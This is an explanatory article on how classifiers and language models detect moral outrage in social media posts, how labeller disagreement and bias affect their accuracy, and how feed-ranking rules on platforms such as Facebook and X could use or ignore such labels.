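A dictionary-based detector can't separate a complaint from a news report that quotes it, and it counts sarcastic praise as sincere. A fine-tuned classifier can use the rest of the sentence, but how well it does so depends on its training examples. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service, labelled counterspeech, which opposes an attack, as hateful. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) lists "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing" among comments that Perspective scored as toxic and people did not.

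A prompt can include direct questions about quotation and sarcasm. Stray and colleagues included a warning about sarcastic posts in their GPT-4o prompt, along with a separate question about them. Even so, on X the ranker discarded posts with high sarcasm scores instead of interpreting them, because posts there are short and often lack context. To recognise the sarcasm in the shelter post, a reader has to know what happens to people who sleep outside in January.

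Language models are also slower and more expensive per post. The rankers in the experiment had half a second to return a feed, so this ranker's team ran GPT-4o in advance on a pool of posts the ranker might add, and used a small, fast classifier to find political posts in each user's live feed.

### What the accuracy figures mean in a feed

In the Oxford note that re-examined moral contagion, Cheng and colleagues compared several methods' classifications of tweets with human labels. The table gives the share of tweets each method classified correctly.

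| Method | Type | Moral or not | Which moral category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFormer | Fine-tuned model | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Prompted language model | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 | Dictionary | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| MoralStrength | Supervised machine learning | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | Dictionary | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | Dictionary | Not given | 0.26 |
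| MoralBERT | Fine-tuned model | Not given | 0.26 |

The best method misjudged whether a tweet was moral about one time in four. Choosing the category was harder, and the oldest dictionary was narrowly the most accurate at it. The two methods at the bottom have identical scores on all three measures in the note, which may reflect a problem in converting their output into categories. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model from 2025, so its result is a poor guide to what larger current models can do.

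An accuracy of 0.76 can still mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose 10% of the posts in a feed are moralized, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.76 (it flags 76% of the moralized posts) and a specificity of 0.76 (it leaves 76% of the others alone). The Oxford figure mixes the two rates, so giving both the same value is an assumption. For 1,000 posts, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
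|---|---|---|---|
| Moralized | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Not moralized | 216 | 684 | 900 |
| Total | 292 | 708 | 1,000 |

Only 76 of the 292 flags are correct, or 26%. This share is called precision, and in general:

**precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are moralized. At the example's prevalence of 10%, raising sensitivity and specificity to 0.90 would raise precision to 50%, and raising them to 0.95 would raise it to 68%. If half the posts were moralized, the original detector would have a precision of 76% without any improvement. The same software could therefore be tolerable in a feed full of politics but useless in one that is mostly family photographs. High accuracy alone is also little evidence that a detector works, because one that never flagged anything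 would classify 90% of the posts in the example correctly.

An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct for these errors and estimate the true share of moralized posts:

**estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example this is (0.292 + 0.76 − 1) ÷ 0.52, which gives the correct 10%. The auditor still can't tell which flagged posts are moralized, so the detector could support a report on the feed but not a fair decision about each author's reach. The correction also fails if the error rates change between topics. Running a second detector is a useful check, and *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) names the Digital Outrage Classifier, which was built for this purpose, as an alternative to its main measure.

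Reading a score as a probability can lead to the same mistake. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean about a 31% chance in a feed where one post in ten is toxic.

### Scores from newer models

In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built a detector called CHARM by fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. They tested how well it recognised each of five moral foundations in nine datasets, mainly using AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post expressing a foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen post that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

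CHARM's AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 on the four datasets that also supplied training examples, and from 0.73 to 0.89 on five that did not. It beat MFormer on all five of the new datasets and on most of the other four. MoVA, which prompts a language model without training it on moral labels, did better than CHARM on short psychological scenarios (0.96 against 0.89) and slightly better on rules of conduct for chatbots. Fine-tuning on news and social media seems to help more with similar material than with abstract questions. Fu and Rizoiu put the cost of running MoVA at about $0.066 per thousand tokens. At 30 tokens a post, that is roughly $2,000 for a million posts.

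Fu and Rizoiu also had three people label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's predictions. Measured against these labels, CHARM's AUC was 0.84, but its average precision, which summarises how often flags are correct across different thresholds, was only 0.56. Several moral categories were rare in the sample, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Fu and Rizoiu advise against using CHARM on its own for high-stakes moderation.

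These comparisons don't show how well the strongest current models would do. They included a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, both well behind the best systems of late 2026. Larger models may well handle quotation and sarcasm better, but a platform would still have to test them on its own posts.

### The outrage classifier in Perspective API

Stray and colleagues used one of Perspective API's experimental classifiers to score moral outrage on Facebook, Reddit and X. The classifier was an adapted version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, fine-tuned on human ratings of online comments, including the 11,973 comments from Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' project. Its AUC for moral outrage was 0.93 on test data.

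That is a good score, but the test differed from a live feed. The 11,973 comments came from news sites between 2015 and 2017. Outrage and the other attributes were rare in the full collection, so the team first used another model to find comments likely to contain them. Outrage that this model missed would be scarce in the sample. A detector trained on the sample could miss it too, and a test on similar comments wouldn't reveal the problem.

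A companion classifier for nuance, meant to recognise comments that consider several points of view, had an AUC of 0.88, but in use it mostly measured comment length. Longer comments probably contain more viewpoints on average, so a model can get a misleadingly high test score by measuring length. Stray and colleagues blamed poor training data and dropped the classifier. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language, which flagged too many constructive posts.

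The outrage scores correlated strongly with the scores for scapegoating and for alienation, which covers portraying someone as inferior or setting "us" against "them". The team averaged the three scores, which makes it harder to separate a post denouncing documented police abuse from one calling the other party's voters evil. The scores may correlate because outraged people often do the other two as well, or because the classifiers all respond to an angry tone. Testing them on posts that have one trait but not the other, such as calm contempt for a whole group or fury at one official over one act, could show which explanation is right.

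### The politics of the labellers

The seven labellers who answered Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' survey all lived around Minneapolis and Saint Paul and had a university degree. Three described themselves as very liberal and three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. One commented that "Anything involving very far right politics was very difficult to remain unbiased". Another said knowing little about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching made some comments hard to understand.

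This doesn't prove the resulting classifier is unfair to conservatives, because the instructions told labellers to take the writer's perspective, and a liberal can recognise a conservative's anger. But the discussions that accompanied higher agreement took place among people with similar politics, so a mistake they all shared would have looked like consensus. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures agreement, not the quality of the labels. Models can also be consistently wrong. In *The Moralization Corpus*, the models worst at recognising moralization, from the Claude and Mistral families, gave the most consistent answers when the prompt changed.

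Recruiting labellers across parties makes political disagreement visible. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) asked Democrats, Republicans and independents to label offensive speech. It compared each person's labels with those of people who shared their politics, those of people who didn't, and the overall majority. It also asked people to predict what the other political groups would find offensive, which helps to distinguish labellers who know that a comment offends others, but disagree with them, from labellers who don't know that it does.

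### Majority labels, and methods that keep disagreement

Most developers give each post the label that the majority chose, so a post that three of five labellers call outraged gets the same label as one that all five do. The majority rule also favours the larger group whenever two groups disagree. Suppose seven liberals and three conservatives label each post, and on some posts every liberal sees an accusation and no conservative does. Those posts all get the liberals' label, so a detector that matched the majority labels perfectly would contradict the conservatives on every one of them.

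In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried to preserve differences in people's moral judgements. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for five moral foundations, with three or four labels for most tweets. Agreement between labellers was low to moderate, and lowest on authority, loyalty and purity. People across the political spectrum tend to endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other three, so a label for disloyalty is probably more contested than a label for cruelty.

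Their model combines a shared reading of the text with the habits of each labeller. For each foundation there are three possible answers: the tweet expresses the virtue, it expresses the vice, or the foundation is absent. In the simpler version of the model:

**score for an answer = score from the text + the labeller's tendency to give that answer**

To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If a text scores 0 for virtue, 1.0 for vice and 1.2 for absent, "absent" is the most likely answer at 47%. For a labeller whose tendencies are 0 for virtue, +0.5 for vice and −0.5 for absent, the scores become 0, 1.5 and 0.7, and "vice" is the most likely at 60%. A fuller version gives each labeller separate weights for the features of the text.

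Ren and colleagues measured how well each model predicted individual people's labels, using F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found. An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 62.6 out of 100, the simpler version 66.8 and the fuller version 72.8. If the disagreement had been just carelessness, knowing who the labeller was shouldn't have helped this much. Two labellers who both leaned towards seeing harm leaned in opposite directions on fairness, so the habits weren't a matter of general strictness or leniency either. Ren and colleagues had no information about the labellers' politics or backgrounds, so they couldn't test whether these explained the patterns.

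The fuller version did much worse at predicting a single combined label for each tweet. To produce one, it had to predict how all 23 people would have labelled the tweet, including people who had never seen that topic. This is a drawback for a feed, which usually needs one label per post.

A simpler way to record disagreement is to store the share of labellers who chose each label, overall and within each group. In the example with seven liberals and three conservatives, the record would be 70% overall, 100% among liberals and 0% among conservatives. A platform could then act only when most people in every group agree. That would protect smaller groups from the majority's reading, but the platform would not act on many posts that one side considers plainly outraged. Storing the shares makes this tradeoff visible, but someone with the authority to set the rule still has to decide whether to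 accept it.

Evaluation can hide disputes as well. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and machine ethical judgements, uses the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth", and excludes items without a usable majority from the score. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a platform can't leave contested posts out of its feed. The study also records people's reasons, which can differ even when their verdicts match. Two people may both condemn a post, one because it is cruel and the other because it is disloyal, and then disagree about the next post.

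### Dialect, identity and language

Early toxicity models often mistook the mention of a group, or the way its members talk, for hostility. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, probably because the model had learned to treat words that appear mainly in insulting comments as signs of an insult. Jigsaw partly fixed this by giving more weight to harmless examples that mentioned the affected groups. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in a retest three years after launch, Perspective did better on the best-known examples but still made errors in common uses.

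Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content too often, and hate against marginalised groups too rarely. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that profanity accounted for 82% of the comments that Perspective scored high for toxicity and people rated low. Among the toxic comments Perspective missed, 39% were attacks on identity and 17% were political. If a platform used such a detector to find outrage, a resident who swore about the shelter's closure could lose reach, while someone who calmly described homeless people as vermin would not.

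Developers no longer have to accept one company's definition, because open-weight moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the definition from a prompt. The prompt can state that dialect, profanity and reclaimed words don't count as hostility, though a developer has to test whether the model applies the rule. Newer tools can still have the old faults. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. CHARM uses a prediction of hate speech to help recognise moral content. This improved its scores, but a prediction biased against a dialect could bias the moral labels too.

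Errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Another study found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold would therefore be stricter for users of some languages than for others.

### How language models misjudge non-Western morality

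Prompted models need no panel of labellers, but their outputs reflect built-in assumptions about what people consider wrong. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team had survey answers about six moral concerns from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

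The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The gaps were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst (2026) quotes Zewail, a graduate student there, as saying that the models portray less Western nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". The team found the same pattern when it surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, so language alone didn't explain the result.

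The models predicted survey answers, so the study doesn't show that they mislabel posts. But they underestimated how much people in most countries care about purity, so a detector built on one of them might miss a complaint about a desecrated grave that local readers would recognise as moral. The human sample came from the internet and may overrepresent educated, globally connected people. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. A platform can check by asking people in each country to label local posts, and should do so anyway before relying on a prompt written elsewhere.

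### Errors that better models can fix, and disputes they can't

Nearly everyone, whatever their politics, would agree on the correct label when a detector attributes a quoted insult to the journalist who reported it, mistakes a dialect for hostility or misses sarcasm. More varied examples, stronger models and access to the rest of the conversation should reduce these errors.

Readers disagree about other posts even when they understand them. "He stayed seated during the anthem" is a plain report to one reader and an accusation of disloyalty to another. The author's earlier posts might show what the author meant, but not whether the sentence itself presents its subject as a matter of right and wrong. Two careful people applying the same definition may never agree about that.

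Developers can avoid many disputes by labelling only what a post expresses. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a post calling it murder condemns someone, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the condemnation is excessive. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes the word "unreasonable", and the GPT-4o prompt includes "inflammatory". Applying either word requires a judgement about what is excessive, so the detector's labels depend on a judgement that people dispute.

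A team can tell an error from a dispute by showing the post to its labellers again, with the full conversation and a clearer definition. If their labels converge, the original problem was missing information. If the labellers split along the same lines as before, it's a dispute. They should come from different political groups and answer separately, because people in a meeting may converge to be agreeable.

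Disagreement among labellers also limits what an accuracy score can show. If labellers agreed completely on 80% of posts and split three to two on the rest, a detector that always matched the majority would score 100% against the majority labels. But it would agree with only 92% of the individual judgements, the highest rate possible for a detector that gives one label per post.

### Auditing by viewpoint, group and language

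An average can hide who bears the errors. Imagine two groups of authors with 200 posts each, of which 40 express outrage.

| Group | Outraged posts missed | Other posts wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 20 | 90% |

If the platform demotes flagged posts, half of group A's outraged posts keep their reach, while group B loses reach on 20 posts that expressed no outrage. The following audit would find this difference. Several of its steps draw on the requirements that Hartmann and colleagues set out for a successor to Perspective API.

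1. **Record what is under test.** Write down the model version, prompt, definition, threshold and date. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.
2. **Sample the live feed.** Draw posts at random, including ones the detector didn't flag, since otherwise its misses stay hidden. Add extra posts from small groups and less common languages, and correct for this when calculating overall figures.
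3. **Recruit several panels.** Include people from the left, centre and right, as well as people who grew up with each dialect and language. Show them the conversation around a post but not the detector's score, and keep every individual label.
4. **Calculate the errors separately.** For each viewpoint, group and language, report the share of outraged posts missed, the share of other posts wrongly flagged and the share of flags that are correct. Do this against each panel's labels as well as the overall majority. Compare the targets of posts as well as their authors.
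5. **Test matched posts.** Change "Republican voters" to "Democratic voters", rewrite a complaint in another dialect or have a native speaker translate it, and see whether the score changes. Fluent readers should first confirm that the meaning and force are the same.
6. **Report the disputed posts.** Set out the posts on which the panels disagree, and count how often the detector's label matches each panel's.
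7. **Publish, repair and repeat.** Let people outside the development team run the audit, state what changed in response, and run it again whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

The cost is moderate for a large company. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 460 posts without outrage from each group. Ten groups would require 4,600 posts, and labelling each post six times would take 27,600 judgements. At 40 posts an hour, the minimum speed for the faster group of labellers in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' project, the work would take 690 hours. At that project's wages of $15 to $18 an hour, it would cost between $10,000 and $12,500, plus recruitment, training and the extra labels needed to find posts without outrage.

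The audit also needs sensitive information, such as post authors' politics or ethnicity. Hartmann and colleagues warn that collecting more context and background data puts the most risk on the people least able to bear it. An auditor can limit this risk by asking volunteers to describe themselves, storing their answers separately from the posts and publishing only totals.

A detector's error rates usually can't all be equal across groups. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 for both of two groups, but 10% of the first group's posts express outrage and 30% of the second's do. Half the flags on the first group will be correct, compared with 79% on the second. The platform should decide before the audit which rate matters most. If flagged posts lose reach, the strongest candidate is the share of non-outraged posts wrongly flagged, because it is an author's chance of losing reach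 on a post that expresses no outrage.

Equal error rates on posts with agreed labels don't show that a detector is politically neutral. If it matches the left-wing panel's labels on 80% of the disputed posts, the platform has in practice adopted that panel's judgement of them.

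## What a ranker can do with the label

Once posts are labelled as moralized, someone still has to decide how the ranker should treat them. The options below are ordered from least to most moral judgement required, and some don't use the label.

The rules give very different results for the four example posts. A denounces documented police abuse, B calls the other party's voters evil, C reports a flood and D shares a recipe. With a like worth 1 and a reply worth 10, the posts score 0.70, 0.85, 0.32 and 0.30. Some rules also need outrage or approval scores, which are invented too. The outrage scores, from 0 to 1, are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D. The approval scores, from 1 to 5, come from whichever party likes the post less, and are 2 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D.

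| Rule | Order | Assumption behind the order |
|---|---|---|
| Measure only | B, A, C, D | Predicted engagement is a good enough guide |
| Cut the reply weight from 10 to 1 | D, A, C, B | A reply is no better a sign of value than a like |
| Let a user turn up "equality" | A, B, C, D | The user's chosen values come first, and engagement breaks ties |
| Rank by the lower party's approval | C, D, A, B | A good post is one that neither party dislikes |
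| Subtract 0.8 for partisan animosity | A, C, D, B | Hostility to the other party's voters is worse than other anger |
| Subtract 0.8 × outrage score | D, C, B, A | Anger makes a feed worse, whatever caused it |

The attack on voters comes last under three of these rules. The report of police abuse comes first under two and last under one, so the choice of rule matters most to people who write posts like A.

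### Measuring without moving posts

A platform that only measures needs a score for each post and its position, since people pay more attention to posts near the top. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the following measure for the values expressed in X's feed, where pleasure and novelty turned out to be the most prominent. It can also be used for outrage:

**exposure = sum over posts of (score ÷ log₂(position + 1))**

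The first post counts in full, the third counts half and the seventh counts a third. In the original order, exposure to outrage is 1.42. Cutting the reply weight would lower it to 0.96, applying the animosity penalty would lower it to 1.31, and applying the outrage penalty would lower it to 0.85. A team trying to minimize this number would choose the outrage penalty, even though that penalty puts the report of police abuse last.

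Authors gain nothing by evading a label that doesn't affect their reach. The platform has more reason to cheat, because it can pick a definition or threshold that makes its feed appear less moralized. Outsiders need to see both the definition and the threshold before they can trust the platform's figure for moralized content.

### Changing what engagement is worth

A platform can also keep its existing predictions and change the weight of each reaction. Cutting the reply weight to 1 moves B from first to last, but the cut applies to useful discussions as well as fights, so a neighbour who asks for advice and gets thirty helpful answers also loses reach.

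Facebook's experience shows how much the weights can matter. In 2018 it reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reports the point values from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If every reply in the example counted as a significant comment, B would score 2.45 and the recipe 0.50.

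Facebook said it wanted to bring friends and family closer together. The documents also show a commercial motive. Metz, who reported on them for CNN Business, found that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017. In the company's tests, the new weights slowed the fall in comments.

Political parties and publishers noticed the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted the party's posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". These accounts support the idea that ranking affects what people write, but they are not independent measurements. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, and a party may prefer to blame an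 algorithm for its own choices. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

Under the 2018 points, an angry-face reaction was worth five likes, but Facebook later cut its weight to zero. Company data scientists then found less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence in people's feeds, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting on internal documents. The change didn't affect angry comments, and it applied to every angry face, including those from people who were angry at the police in post A. An author could get around it by asking readers to comment or to click a different reaction.

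Facebook also tried changing weights for particular subjects. It had boosted posts that it predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. According to Hagey and Horwitz, early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend the change if that reduced engagement. In 2021, the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

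A rule like this needs a classifier for topics but not for morality. In the example, cutting the reply weight to 1 only for political posts would reduce A's score to 0.16 and B's to 0.13 and leave C's and D's unchanged. The order would become C, D, A, B, and the report of police abuse would rank below the recipe only because it is political.

### X's claim to have cut ragebait

On August 18, 2026, after press coverage of an audit of X's feed, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that the ranking no longer favoured replies as it once had. Bier called the model that predicts replies the largest contributor to "ragebait" and said that a change the previous month had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*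 (2026).

The claim is unverified. Bier's post didn't define ragebait or give any data, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that X had not formally responded. Its reporter wrote that their own feed suggested the claim was wrong, but this is only an anecdote. A month earlier, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a boost for users' replies under their friends' posts. It isn't clear whether this was part of the same change.

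The mechanism is plausible, though, because a boost for friends moves strangers' posts down the feed without lowering their scores. In the example, a reply to a friend's post would be worth 150 instead of 10. If a friend shared the recipe, its score would rise from 0.30 to 1.70, above the 0.85 for a stranger's attack on voters. But if the friend wrote the attack, it would score 12.05. The rule depends on who posted and has no term for hostility, so it would help most in feeds where the infuriating posts come from strangers. Authors could also trade follows to become "friends" with as many people as possible.

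X may also have started to penalise posts that fish for replies. Mick's December 2026 thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In X's public code, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. One switch is missing from that code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active. The thread is one user's unverified reading of the code, made with the help of an AI model.

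The code X released in 2025 left out the ranking weights, but Mick lists some from the newer release. A like adds 0.708 to a post's score, and a reply between people who follow each other adds 20, about 28 times as much. A predicted "not interested" response subtracts 55.72, which cancels nearly 79 likes. If the ranker learns from people who press "not interested", an author's organised opponents could press it to push that author's posts down the ranking.

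Mick also describes a rule that X has built but not switched on. A stranger's post would lose 70% of its score if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X's name for this pattern is "negativity". But people also repost flood warnings and appeals for missing children without liking them, so the rule could demote posts that are urgent rather than negative. An author who understood the rule could try to avoid it by asking followers to like the post whenever they repost it.

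### Letting users choose the values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a feed with sliders for 19 values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and equality. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets each slider between −1, to see less of a value, and 1, to see more. The system then ranks posts by:

**score = sum over values of (slider setting × post's rating for that value)**

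Suppose someone gives equality a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5. A post rated 5 for equality and 2 for pleasure would score 5 − 1 = 4. Posts with equal scores keep their order from the engagement ranking.

If A in the four-post feed gets 5 for equality and the others get 0, a user who turned up only that slider would see A first, then B, C and D in their original order. The attack on voters would still outrank the recipe. Turning up tolerance wouldn't fix this, because the model gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts unrelated to it. The sliders can bring tolerant posts to the top, but they can't rank an intolerant post below a neutral one for being intolerant. This matters less in a feed with hundreds of candidates, since posts that support the chosen values can fill the first screens.

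The researchers ran two experiments on X to see whether people could recognise the feeds these settings produced. In the first, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared pairs of feeds made from their own timelines, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one by X's engagement ranking. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The rate varied by value and was, for example, 90% for caring but only 47% for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

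In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could change only one, others up to five or all 19. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more. Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the new order had almost no correlation with the engagement order (0.06, where 1 means an identical order). Their settings moderately matched the values they reported in the questionnaire.

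This shows that people can use such controls to make a recognisably different feed, but not that they would prefer it after a month, because each person took part in a single session and the main test was recognition. Most users may also never touch the sliders, in which case the platform's defaults would still determine what they see.

Sliders move much of the moral choice from the company to the user, but someone still picks the list of values and the model that rates posts. Sliders could also create echo chambers. The 2023 audit of Twitter gives some reason for concern, because a simulated feed built from what users said they wanted showed fewer posts from the other side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from what is typical in the population, so that nobody can completely silence a competing value.

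Authors could game the ratings by adding the language of popular values. For example, a supplement seller might open with a paragraph about family and tradition. Authors can't see each reader's settings, but a politician's team could probably guess which values its followers had turned up.

### Rewarding approval from both parties

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, or posts with traits thought to help such people talk. *Bridging Systems*, by Ovadya and Thorburn, says the aim is mutual understanding and respect across divides, which doesn't mean making everyone believe the same things.

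One version, called diverse approval, scores each post by the approval of the less favourable group:

**score = the lower of (Democrats' approval, Republicans' approval)**

Strong support from one party can make up for dislike from the other if the score is an average, but not if it is a minimum. If Democrats give the report of police abuse 5 and Republicans give it 2, its average is 3.5 but its minimum is 2. Scoring by the minimum therefore gives each party something close to a veto, even over a true report.

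Stray and colleagues tested a real version in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, their field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. GPT-4o-mini predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Democrat and the average Republican would find a post. A post qualified as bridging if both predicted scores were at least 3, whether or not any actual Democrats or Republicans approved of it. Posts had a better chance of selection if the lower of their two scores was higher.

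Besides reordering posts, the ranker replaced every post about political or social issues with a qualifying one. If too few posts were about such issues, it added qualifying posts until they made up at least 15% of the feed. In the example, it would replace A and B. It would probably also replace C with another qualifying post, if the classifier treated flood news as a social issue.

The replacements came mainly from news media with little political slant, civil society organisations, governors and national legislators. From mid-November 2024, the team also filtered out posts about city and state issues. The ranker could therefore replace a resident's complaint about the closure of a night shelter with a senator's post about housing, but not with another resident's post about the shelter. Restricting the replacements this way is a large editorial choice, even though the method's appeal is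 that the platform doesn't have to judge content itself.

Leaked documents contain evidence that Facebook tested something similar for comments, ranking them by positive engagement from diverse audiences, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Facebook found that comments with such engagement were better, and that users were far less likely to report them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence. Stray and colleagues say that Meta previously used diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments. Whether it still does is unverified. Meta says in *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* that it orders comments by what a user is likely to find interesting, based on factors such as relevance and popularity.

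A ranking rule that works for comments under one post may do badly across a whole feed. Comments on the same post share a subject, but a feed ranker has to compare posts about police abuse with posts about recipes. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version of bridging can raise the quality of the top-ranked sites but also push down controversial topics. They suggest that bridging may need to account for topic. For instance, a platform could compare a post about police abuse only with other posts about policing, and decide separately how much of the feed should cover that subject.

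If the scores come from real reactions, a campaign could set up fake accounts that pose as the other party's supporters and approve the campaign's posts. Real partisans could also withhold approval from accurate posts that embarrass their side. If a language model predicts the scores, authors only need to sound agreeable enough for the model to predict approval. Some authors would write with the other side in mind, as the rule intends, while others would avoid contested subjects.

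### Moving partisan animosity down

A penalty for partisan animosity needs a classifier that can identify a post's target as well as its tone. In the example, the classifier finds animosity only in B. The penalty subtracts 0.8 from B's score, which leaves it at 0.05 and gives the order A, C, D, B. The report of police abuse keeps its score because it doesn't target the officers as supporters of a party.

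Piccardi and colleagues used the broader category of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) in their experiment on X. Their system pushed a political post down if a language model found at least four of the category's eight attitudes in it, though users could still reach the post by scrolling far enough. Post B might not meet that threshold. Calling the other party's voters evil clearly expresses partisan animosity and perhaps social distrust, but it doesn't support violence or undemocratic candidates. With a threshold of one, the system would push down B, but also a post that merely opposed a compromise between the parties, since opposition to bipartisanship is one of the eight attitudes.

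The size of the penalty also matters. Subtracting more than 0.15 puts B below A, but B comes last only if the penalty is more than 0.55. Halving B's score would leave it at 0.425, still ahead of the flood and the recipe. Facebook had this problem on a much larger scale, according to Nieman Lab. The company could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Piccardi and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the post's position directly instead of its score.

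Facebook also considered stronger measures for places at risk of violence. Gizmodo's index of leaked documents lists an experiment meant to reduce "inflammatory content and misinformation" in countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. A platform could apply an animosity penalty only during periods of particular danger, though someone would have to decide when those periods begin and end.

An author who wants to keep attacking the other party can get around the classifier by naming the party's leaders instead of its voters, or by using a nickname the model doesn't recognise. Under the AAPA rule, they could also split one message into several posts that each express fewer than four of the eight attitudes. The model scored only text, so an attack inside a picture could escape too.

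### Moving outrage down

An outrage penalty needs only a score for how much moral anger a post expresses. Subtracting 0.8 times that score leaves the recipe at 0.30, the flood at 0.24, the attack on voters at 0.21 and the report of police abuse at −0.02. Changing the size of the penalty can't put A above B, because B has the higher engagement score and A has the higher outrage score. Dropping engagement from the formula wouldn't help either, because A would still have the larger penalty.

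This rule depends most on moral judgement, although it looks neutral because it treats all anger alike. To justify it, a platform has to believe that a feed is better with less outrage even when the outrage is deserved. Someone who values anger at police abuse will reject the rule however accurate the classifier is.

Stray and colleagues gave outrage a much smaller role in another of their rankers, which used classifiers from Jigsaw's Perspective API. Its formula was:

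**score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity**

Bridging is the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity. Toxicity is the average of four: toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat. Persuasion is the average of three: fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Moral outrage is one third of that combined score, which is one third of persuasion. Because persuasion counts half, outrage has a weight of −1/18, a third the size of reasoning's +1/6.

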